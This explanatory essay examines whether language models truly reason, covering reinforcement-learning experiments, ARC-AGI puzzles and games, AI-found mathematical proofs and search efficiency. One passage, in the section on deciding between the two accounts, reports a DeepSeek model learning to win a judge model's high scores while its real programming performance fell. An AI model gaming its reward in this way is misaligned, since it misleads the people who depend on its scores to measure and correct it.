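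The experiment shows that the base model could carry out most of the steps if something else chose the direction at a few points, but it doesn't show that those choices were trivial. In a proof, the choice of method can matter more than the next hundred lines of algebra. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so a model may be able to gain accuracy without losing as much variety.

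### When better steps make new solutions

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by making simple steps more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts (pass@256). If training on shorter problems raised its accuracy to 95% per step, it would solve the problem 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

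So "adds reasoning" and "makes retrieval more reliable" can describe the same change, since the first refers to performance on whole problems and the second to the process behind each step. But training needs the shorter problems, because a model that always fails gets no useful reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this lack of reward as the reason standard training has trouble moving past the base model's limits.

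Longer and more varied training may also help. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the 2025 paper ProRL argues that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model failed even with many attempts. Wen and colleagues say ProRL also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a small model's results by 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% on maths. These gains don't settle the dispute, because both sides expect training to raise scores.

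Abdulsalam and colleagues' own experiment is more informative, because they knew everything in the training data. They trained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters, one rule at a time. For example, if the rules replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the right single letter. On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time exceeded the 256-token limit.

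With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of the test problems but none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", that never appeared as single steps in its original training. The researchers could check every rewrite against the rules, and most of the shortcuts were valid.

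A model trained only on its own successful attempts improved quickly at first, then stalled, and it picked up many invalid shortcuts. A successful attempt can contain bad steps, and a model that imitates the attempt learns those too. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it makes a step less likely if it appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on a task of simplifying logical circuits.

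This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can build something the base model practically never produces. But each valid shortcut combines rules the model already knew, and the token limit made the shortcuts necessary. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of the same problems without shortcuts.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found no new strategies after reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping back to 0 after 10, with scrambled names for the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They first taught models to work through the operations forwards, backwards, or both ways, and then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems.

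Models that knew both methods learned which one suited each problem and reached at least 95% accuracy. Those that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and those that knew only the backward method at about 50%. They never discovered the missing method during reinforcement learning. However, it ran for only 500 to 1,000 steps, while the shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment began to spread after about 5,000. The steps aren't directly comparable, but the runs may have been too short for the models to discover the missing method.

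Results on combining skills are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two maths skills separately usually failed problems that needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models trained to write simulations of moving objects passed all the tests on 60–70% of problems that combined skills in new ways. That paper suggests that code is easier because a programmer can join two working parts, whereas a maths problem may need a new plan. Training directly on combined tasks seems to help. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that this training also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough to teach models to combine them.

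In both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*, accuracy on problems that need a completely different kind of solution stayed near zero after reinforcement learning. The evidence from small models is therefore much stronger for reinforcement learning producing new combinations of known steps than for it producing new kinds of reasoning.

### The comparison with Go

People who expect more from reinforcement learning often point to Go. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned without human games and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. DeepSeek's researchers hope for something similar. They left worked solutions out of R1-Zero's training because they thought human examples might keep the model from finding better methods of its own.

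In 2016 an earlier version, AlphaGo, won its second game against the champion Lee Sedol after playing a now-famous move, move 37, that looked like a mistake to the commentators. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises an essay on the move by Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers. A network trained on human games gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it only after a separate search through thousands of possible continuations showed that it led to a better position.

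The network could already play move 37 by the standard of pass@k, since it would probably have suggested the move at least once in 10,000 attempts. But it had no way to identify that suggestion as better than the others. A base model can therefore produce a solution by chance without being able to find it deliberately, and learning to do so is a large part of what we mean by solving a problem.

Graepel argued that language models still lack the separate search that made move 37 possible, because a chain of thought only extends the same next-token prediction. He also objected that models have no record of their beliefs that anyone can inspect and often make up explanations afterwards. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that people have the same faults. Graepel answered that people also reason badly without pencil and paper and a disciplined method. Duvenaud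 then suggested that language models might only need similar tools, which is close to what Rumelhart and colleagues said about people in 1986.

Yue and colleagues give two reasons why reinforcement learning's success in Go may not carry over to language models. First, a language model has vastly more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, so it can't start from scratch and find rewards by chance. It has to start from patterns learned from text. Second, those patterns make some early successes possible but also keep most attempts close to familiar solutions, and attempts that stray too far usually turn into nonsense.

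### What would decide between the two accounts

Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval could explain why reasoning models have improved most in maths and coding, where a verifier can provide a clear training signal. He told Quanta Magazine that a model can succeed in these fields by absorbing enough examples of what the steps look like, without learning a general procedure.

The rival account predicts the same pattern, because search also needs a reliable way to recognise success. When DeepSeek's researchers used another model to judge how helpful the answers were, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model had learned to produce answers that the judge scored highly whether or not they were better. Fast progress in subjects where answers can be checked therefore doesn't favour either account.

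A better test would start with a base model whose training data are completely known and lack a particular strategy. Researchers would first confirm that the model never uses the strategy correctly, even with many attempts and plenty of tokens. They would then train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers, and check whether it begins to use the strategy correctly and can do so on problems unlike those used in this training. If the model can only do approximate retrieval, the strategy should not appear however long the training lasts, but it should eventually appear if search and reward can find strategies missing from the data.

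Krishnamurthy and colleagues' forward-only models failed a close version of this test, though after a short run. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model passed a weaker version, in which the missing strategy was a combination of known rules. Nobody outside the companies can run the test on the strongest commercial models, because their training data are secret. The nearest substitute is to look at these models' solutions to open mathematical problems. A finished solution can't have been in the training data, but the strategy behind it might have been.

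## What do unfamiliar puzzles and open mathematical problems show?

A model can't have memorised the solution to a puzzle nobody outside the test has seen, or to a problem nobody had solved before, so people on both sides of the dispute accept new problems as a fair test. Chollet designed each ARC puzzle around a rule the solver hasn't seen before, and Bubeck's main evidence that models reason is a proof that no mathematician had found.

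Puzzles and open problems have different strengths as tests. A puzzle designer can keep the puzzles secret and give the same ones to people, but each puzzle is small. Experts have already tried and failed to solve a famous open problem, so it clearly isn't easy, but a model may have borrowed its approach from the large literature on the problem.

### Coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two versions of Chollet's test, have the same format as ConceptARC, with a few example pairs of grids and a new grid to change by the same rule. Here is a very small puzzle in that style, with digits for colours, 0 for an empty square and slashes between rows:

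| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 3 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 4 / 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 3 4 |
| Test | 2 0 0 / 3 0 6 / 0 0 0 | ? |

Several rules fit the first example. Perhaps every coloured square falls to the bottom, or only 3s fall, or only squares in the top row fall. In the second example a 4 falls, and a 3 falls from the middle row, so only the first rule fits both examples.

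Unlike either example, the test grid has two coloured squares in one column. If the squares are solid, the 2 lands on top of the 3, and the answer is 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 / 3 0 6. A solver who went by the look of the examples would notice that every finished grid has colour only in its bottom row, and might answer 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 3 0 6, losing the 2.

Language models did badly on such puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted by Willison. OpenAI's o3 then reached 76% and 88%, but it had trained on the public practice puzzles, so it had seen the format. But the foundation that runs the tests also used 100 private puzzles to detect models that had only adapted to the public ones, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

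The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are still easy for people but harder for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition, where entries have to run cheaply, solved 24% of them at $0.20 per puzzle. A year later the winner solved 91%. The large commercial models do slightly better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Nine other models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the few puzzles they still miss may be odd or ambiguous.

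In 2024 Chollet predicted that larger models would still be unable to solve problems that fitted none of their templates. These scores are evidence against that prediction, but the strength of the evidence depends on how new the puzzles are. Each puzzle has a new rule, but the format has been public for years, and developers can write as many practice puzzles about falling, mirroring and filling as they like. A model with enough practice may have a template for each of these ideas and only need to choose between them. *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that the best models' reasoning was still tied to what their knowledge covered.

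Repetition also helped. ARC Prize (2025) described 2025 as the year of the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. ARC puzzles suit this method because the examples provide a partial check on any proposed rule. For instance, the second example immediately rules out "only 3s fall". Most problems outside puzzles and programming don't come with such a check.

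### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaces the puzzles with small games. At each turn the player gets a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and a list of allowed actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the game gives no rules, no list of objects and no goal. The player has to try things, see what changes, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to do it.

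The designers of the ARC-AGI-3 games left out cultural knowledge that a model would usually rely on, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. For example, knowing that hearts usually stand for lives in video games shouldn't help. The designers also test models on unpublished games. A player who does well must therefore have learned each game while playing it.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, so trying every button until something works earns little. For each level, ARC Prize compares the player's number of actions with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A player gets 100% only by finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. People can solve all the games, but most score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates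 from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

At launch, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. The best scored 0.51%. The table shows the scores since then. ARC Prize runs models through a "harness", software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In its standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write for itself. Since September, ARC Prize has also used a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

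| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Opus 5 is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standard scores for the last three models, which the foundation published on 4 December. (Its list of results gives Fable 5.2 97.7% without naming the harness. This is presumably the adapter score, since the OpenAI and Google figures in the same list are.)

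The best score went from almost nothing to the maximum in eight months. In March 2026 Chollet said that models got lost in these games because they relied on memorisation and retrieval. The unpublished games were still unfamiliar, so either the models came to rely less on memorisation and retrieval, or retrieval can do more than he thought. The speed of the change leaves some room for the second explanation. Because 25 games had been public since March, developers could have built many more of the same kind and trained models on them. The test rules out memorising the unpublished games, but models could still have been trained in the general skill of exploring strange grid games.

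### Forgetting between moves

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an open problem about networks, and had finished the game *Pokémon FireRed*. When OpenAI's researchers read through its attempts on the test, the model seemed to think for a long time about every move and learn very little.

They blamed two features of the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square, that limit holds at most about 42 grids.

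Suppose the model tries a button in several positions and works out that it opens a door only when a block is on the left. The record shows which buttons the model pressed and how the grid changed, but not what it concluded. The model has to work out the rule again on its next move, and eventually the moves it needs to do so are gone from the record too.

OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's reasoning and the other to summarise the old part of the conversation instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It needed less thinking per move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

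The test is evidence about iteration because the two runs differed in how much of the model's earlier work came back as input. The network's weights were the same in both, so the model had memorised the same amount. Small transformers trained to track five cups also failed when researchers kept them from reading their own partial results. Here the same kind of loss made a large commercial model play worse over a long game, where it couldn't redo all its earlier thinking at each move.

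OpenAI changed both settings together, so its figures don't show how much each contributed. Part of the gain may also come from matching the conditions the models were trained in. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, so a harness that deletes it both removes information and puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained with its earlier reasoning deleted might have learned to write better notes.

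ARC Prize's own results with GPT-6 Astra, which don't depend on OpenAI's tests, also suggest that the missing reasoning lowered its scores. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at both. Thinking harder about each move made up for some of the lost reasoning, but extra effort barely changed the score once Astra could keep its reasoning. Astra also cost less to run at maximum effort than at medium, because it finished the games in fewer moves.

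Without the adapter, Gemini 4 Argon lost 48 percentage points and Claude Fable 5.2 lost only about 16, although the two did equally well with it. Fable may be better at choosing what to write down. The adapter score is probably the better measure of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, since human players also remember their own thoughts and the adapter adds no strategy or knowledge of the game. But the standard score is better for comparing companies, and it has the advantage that outsiders can read the notes, while they can't read the "opaque" reasoning that the adapter carries over.

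Other teams helped models remember in different ways. The winning paper in the 2026 competition, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), the model saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, and learns about a game only through these files and its current text. Zeng and colleagues go further and have the model write each game as a program. By the team's own count, this brought Claude models to about 99% on the public games as early as July.

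Memory doesn't explain all of the progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without its earlier reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with its own. The true difference is probably larger, because Astra's score is from unpublished games and Sol's is from public ones, on which Sol does better. The later model must be better at the individual steps, at note-taking, or at both.

### Notes in shorthand

ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a small set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. In one game it wrote a note that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which records the level, the direction a central piece points, and the lengths of the moving parts. Astra also noted which control performs which operation.

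Such a note serves the same purpose as the written row of cups. It reduces 4,096 coloured squares to a few exact facts, so the next step doesn't need the picture. A network that predicts tokens by fuzzy matching produced the note, but its content is exact. It gives a length as 1, and a plan that treated that length as 2 would fail.

Like Claude's account of 36 + 59, a tidy note doesn't prove that the model used it as a reader would. But Astra's moves provide a separate check. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be very hard to do with a wrong picture of how the games work.

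Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took the result as support for his position. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) writes that he has argued for nearly ten years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and that OpenAI's system now builds them. He calls this impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects it to work best where answers can be checked and to run into many problems on open-ended tasks.

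Marcus and Chollet both thought that ordinary networks lacked something symbolic. Astra's notes suggest that they were right about the need for symbols, but they may have been wrong that someone would have to build them in. This is hard to judge because OpenAI keeps Astra's design secret and, as Marcus complains, outsiders know little about how it works.

### One unit apart

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem: if you put n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart?

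If the points form a row with a gap of one unit, n − 1 pairs are one unit apart. In a square grid with the same gap, each point away from the edge has four neighbours one unit away. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 4n/2 = 2n pairs. A finer grid, where one unit is five steps, gives more pairs. Moving five steps along a row or column covers one unit, and so does moving three steps along one and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting all directions, each point away from the edge has 12 partners, so there are about 6n pairs.

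The trick works with other lengths, and the larger the grid, the more partners each point can have. But the number of partners grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better than this. In symbols, for any fixed ε above zero, however small, the number of pairs is below

n^(1 + ε)

once n is large enough. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved a weaker limit, in which the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(4/3). Nobody managed to bring it down to the limit that Erdős expected.

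In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For some fixed positive ε, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + ε) pairs for infinitely many values of n. As n grows, the ratio of their pairs to the grid's keeps growing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

This is unusually good evidence. Quanta Magazine reports that the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system built for geometry, and that it solved the problem in one shot. No mathematician corrected it along the way, and Bubeck's comments suggest that no proof checker did either. A proof fails if one essential step is wrong, so the model either made very few mistakes or found and repaired them itself.

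It also matters that the model proved the conjecture false. Fuzzy matching tends to fill a gap with something typical, and people typically write that a famous conjecture is probably true.

"One shot" describes only the attempt that worked, not how many other open problems the model tried and failed to solve. Solving one problem in a thousand would still be remarkable, but it would mean the method usually fails. Since OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, outsiders can check the proof but can't see how many dead ends came before it.

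People played a larger part in the best-known result so far. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line. The conjecture has precise consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is weaker evidence than the Erdős result of what a model can do by itself, because it's unclear which of the important ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude.

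### Recombination and new ideas

A correct new proof of a hard theorem is reasoning by any performance standard, but whether the process that produced it was reasoning is still open to dispute. A sceptic can say that the model was trained on nearly all of published mathematics and combined known methods in a way that nobody had happened to try. On this reading, the model contributed very broad knowledge and the capacity to try many combinations, and the proof shows only that the necessary methods already existed.

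This extends Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval, and some results fit it well. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in several branches of mathematics. The rediscovered solutions may well have been in the training data in some form, and we would expect small improvements to known solutions from trying a great many variations.

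Recombination does not fully explain how a model finds a long proof. Suppose that a proof has 200 steps, with 50 reasonable choices at each. That gives 50²⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁴⁰, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Something must have guided the model towards the few that work. When AlphaGo found move 37, a separate search program supplied some of the guidance. In the unit distance proof, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the guidance came from the network and its own chain of thought.

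People also build proofs from known pieces, so if recombining known ideas doesn't count as reasoning, most mathematicians would fail the same test. Chollet himself said that someone proving a theorem relies on the remembered shape of other proofs.

Inferring a humanlike process from the result would be just as wrong. Mitchell and Izmailov both reminded Quanta Magazine's reporter of the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. People had found it hard to imagine that brute-force search could do that. The computer won by examining a huge number of positions, which is nothing like the way masters play.

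Some mathematical advances introduce new ideas as well as connecting known ones. In about 1830, Évariste Galois investigated which equations can be solved with a formula by studying the ways of swapping an equation's solutions around. This led to the concept of a group, which mathematicians now use throughout the subject. The unit distance problem was open, but that doesn't mean solving it required a new concept like this. One sign that a proof contains a new idea is that other people use the idea on different problems, which can take years to happen.

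The organisers of the ARC Prize make a similar distinction. In Faisal's summary, they think the year's results show that the best models can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. They cite the Riemann proof and an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and think both draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. They say an "invention gap" remains, meaning tasks that require a new idea and not just applying known ones.

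"Exhaustively" may understate what the proofs achieved, since any search can reach only a small fraction of the possible combinations. The point about formalising is stronger, because Erdős and Riemann chose the questions and stated them exactly, and every game in ARC-AGI-3 had a built-in goal, even if players had to find it. None of these tests measures whether a model can notice that a question is worth asking.

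The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, a test aimed at the invention gap, in early 2027. Such a test will be hard to design because the designers have to know in advance what a good answer looks like, so the idea can be new only to the solver. A model may have been trained on the idea if it has ever appeared in print. With unpublished ideas, the designers must recognise a good one that they didn't think of themselves, and mathematicians often disagree about whether an idea is good even when they all accept the proof.

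## How much does reasoning in text cost, and would hidden steps be cheaper?

The proofs of 2026 show that a model can find the right steps among an enormous number of possible ones, but not how much computation this took. A method that works may still be far from the best one. To judge its efficiency, it helps to know how little computation a search could need in principle.

### A yardstick for search

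In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin found a general way to solve any problem whose solutions a verifier can check. He recalls that he got it from constructions that Andrei Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff had used to measure the complexity of information. The method tries every possible program, but spends more time on the likelier ones. As Schmidhuber explains in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, it works in phases. In phase i, each program p runs for at most

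2ⁱ × P(p)

steps, where P(p) is the probability that the searcher gave p in advance. If no program has solved the problem, the budget doubles and the next phase begins. A program that needs T(p) steps gets them once 2ⁱ reaches T(p)/P(p), so the whole search takes about

T(p) / P(p)

steps, give or take a small factor. A solution can therefore be expensive because it runs slowly or because the searcher thought it unlikely.

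Suppose the right program is 30 bits long. A searcher with no experience can only treat each bit as a coin toss, which leaves 2³⁰, or about a billion, equally likely programs. Now suppose that a network trained on similar problems guesses each bit in turn, and that a verifier tests the finished program. The average number of tries depends on how good the guesses are:

| Probability of guessing each bit correctly | Average number of tries |
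|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 808 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 million |
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 1.1 billion |
| 0.4 | 870 billion |

At 0.8, the network gets one bit in five wrong and hardly any of its programs work, but the search is still over a million times faster than blind search. This is probably the best argument for building a reasoner on fuzzy pattern matching. The matching only has to be better than chance, because the verifier rejects the programs that don't work.

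The last row shows that a network that has learned the wrong habits for a problem, such as subtracting every number in the question, can be far worse than no guide at all. The searcher can limit this risk by spending half of the time on coin tosses. At worst, the search then takes twice as many tries as a blind search, but that is still about two billion tries.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) apply Levin's idea to language models. They prove that the largest possible speed-up, counted in doublings, equals the number of bits of information that the training data share with the solution. In the example, guesses that are right 80% of the time speed up the search by about 2²⁰. Training has in effect supplied 20 of the program's 30 bits, and the search must find the other ten.

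Levin's method is provably optimal in the sense that it is slower than any rival by at most a constant factor, which depends on the rival but not on the problem. Without a guide, that factor can be so large that the method is useless, so anyone who calls a way of reasoning "optimal" needs to say how large the constant is.

Looking only at the attempt that worked can also make us underestimate how much computation a search took. Achille and Soatto give the example of a machine that guesses the first part of a secret string and tries every ending. With a 30-bit string, it could guess the first 20 bits and try all 1,024 possible endings. A successful attempt is quick, but only about one attempt in a million guesses the first 20 bits correctly. They therefore measure the computation behind an attempt as its length divided by its probability. By this measure, the one successful chain of thought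 behind OpenAI's unit distance proof doesn't tell us how much computation the proof took.

Achille and Soatto conclude that writing out one complete chain of thought after another until one succeeds is a poor strategy. A chain that has gone wrong can run for a very long time, and a few such chains can take up most of the total time. It is better to set time limits, start again, and return to promising attempts later, as a person does when stuck on a proof. This assumes a reliable verifier, which they admit is a narrow case.

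### Learning when to turn back

In the 30-bit example, the verifier checks only finished programs. If it could check each bit as soon as the network guessed it, the network would need about 38 guesses instead of 808 whole programs. Most reasoning falls between these two cases, because a wrong step often becomes obvious only several steps later.

*From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) illustrates this with a proof that a² + b² = 6c² has no solution in which a, b and c are positive whole numbers and no two of them share a factor. One idea is to divide both sides by some number and compare the remainders. Dividing by 2 doesn't rule out a solution, because if a and b are both odd, neither side leaves a remainder. Dividing by 3 does, because the right side leaves no remainder, while the left side leaves 1 or 2, since a square leaves 0 or 1 and a and b can't both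 be multiples of 3. A textbook would print only the part about 3, so a model that learns from textbooks rarely sees anyone try 2, notice the problem and go back.

They construct artificial problems on which the usual ways of learning to search fail:

- Imitating finished solutions: the model practises only on correct beginnings, so it doesn't know what to do after a mistake. In one problem, only the opening step is hard to learn. Training always supplies that step, so the model seems nearly perfect, but it gets about half the answers wrong when it works alone.
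- Exploring many paths a little at a time: if mistakes show up late, the number of paths to keep open grows exponentially.
- Following one path and going back a single step at each dead end: the search can waste an exponential amount of time below an early mistake.
- Reinforcement learning from final answers: if almost every attempt fails, the model gets no useful reward.

Their remedy is to train the model to recognise a dead end and jump straight back to the last good step. The model starts with the final steps of worked solutions and gradually moves towards the beginning, making its own mistakes and learning to recover from them. Suppose that at every point it finds a good next step with probability γ, and that it almost never jumps back to the wrong place. Then the number of dead ends is at most

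(B − 1)(T − 1), where B = ln(T/δ)/γ, rounded up

Here T is the maximum length of a chain, and the search fails with probability at most 4δ. With T = 100, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the model reaches a solution at least 96% of the time and meets at most 4,554 dead ends. If it started over after each mistake, a chain of 98 steps would take more than 10⁶⁸ attempts on average.

The promise depends on γ staying roughly constant as the problem goes on. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured γ on a logic task where each step requires combining all the information given so far. In small models, γ fell at an increasing rate as the chain grew, and the strongest models only partly avoided this decline. The bound also allows very few jumps that go back too far, since each one throws away good work.

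Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are probably too pessimistic about reinforcement learning. They see no good reason to expect backtracking to appear by itself, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to go back over its steps, starting from problems it could already sometimes solve. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning is better than imitation at teaching models to backtrack efficiently. Their objection is stronger for problems that a model almost never solves.

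Learning to search within a chain of thought may mainly save compute. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found good evidence that learning to search this way makes search more efficient, but only weak evidence that it leads to new ways of reasoning. Taking a majority vote over enough ordinary attempts could give better results, but would use more compute.

### What longer reasoning buys

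Longer reasoning usually helps, but each improvement tends to cost more than the last. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost per puzzle, and a model's score typically levels off as it thinks for longer. In an extreme case, spending at least a hundred times as much on each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle cut the failure rate of OpenAI's o3 from 24% to 12%.

The yardstick makes this less surprising. A hundred is about 2⁶·⁶, so a hundredfold budget lets a blind search reach programs less than seven bits longer. A better guide can shorten the search by much more than a hundredfold. Better guides are also why prices have fallen so quickly, although cheaper chips and plain price cuts contribute too.

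Scores in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% to 91% at a roughly fixed price, since each entry can spend at most $50 on 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle. The limit doesn't cover training done in advance, so teams may have shifted some of their spending there.

*Reasoning for a tenth of a cent* (2026), a newsletter article from August, gives figures that imply that GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap commercial model, cost about 0.8 cents per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle at low effort. It solved 34.2% of the puzzles, so each solved puzzle cost about 2.3 cents, compared with about $260 for o3 in 2024. But o3 solved more than twice as many puzzles, and the ones that Luna missed were presumably harder. OpenAI had also just cut its prices by 80%, which doesn't imply an equal reduction in computation.

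Longer reasoning sometimes brings no benefit. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked nine reasoning models 400 questions about statistics, such as the share of Americans who had ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Most were tested at low, medium and high effort, and accuracy did not consistently improve with effort. Claude Opus 4.5's typical error stayed at about 23% of the true value. GPT-5.2's fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, then hardly changed at high. Gemini 3 Pro's appeared to rise from 16% to 21%, but at low effort it had left more than a fifth of the questions unanswered, and these were probably harder than average.

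The likely reason is that answering these questions depends mostly on knowledge. More steps can combine remembered facts in new ways but can't supply missing ones, and the model has no verifier to check which estimate is closest. Longer reasoning also didn't make the models better at judging their own uncertainty. Ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 9–44% of the time. Hobor and colleagues also cite a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets sharply reduced accuracy while the models remained confident.

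### The comparison with people

People learn to reason from far less text than language models do. Someone who reads or hears 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) trained small research models on 250 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much, and these models still failed most school maths problems.

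This comparison leaves out that the person has also spent those years seeing, moving objects around and being corrected, with a brain that evolution had already shaped. It also leaves out that the model picks up facts from many more subjects than any person studies, and that developers can copy a trained model for millions of users, while every child has to learn arithmetic from scratch. The figures are good evidence that language models use text inefficiently, but they don't fairly measure everything that either the person or the model needs in order to learn.

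ARC puzzles are a less clean test than they seem, because people and models get the same two or three examples but start with different preparation. A person already knows about objects and symmetry, and a commercial model may have practised on a huge number of similar puzzles. The developer mvakde suspects in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that artificial practice puzzles explain much of the recent progress, because models without the later stages of training still score in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. The prices on the leaderboard also leave out the cost of that training.

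### Looping instead of writing

A model that reasons in text runs its whole network to produce each token, and many of those runs produce only words like "therefore" and "the". Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 records at most 17 bits, although the network's last layer holds thousands of numbers. Latent reasoning also runs the network repeatedly, but feeds its internal numbers directly back into it instead of turning them into words.

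Coconut, a design that researchers at Meta and their collaborators published in 2024, lets an ordinary language model reason in hidden steps. Instead of writing a token at each of these steps, the model uses the list of numbers from its last layer as its next input. In principle, such a list can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

Looped transformers repeat layers instead. A normal transformer with 24 layers has 24 different sets of weights. A looped one might have 12 and send its data through them twice. Saunshi and colleagues first tried this on adding 32 three-digit numbers without written steps. A network with one layer never got the answer right. A network that repeated one layer 12 times got 99.6% right, almost matching a network with 12 different layers.

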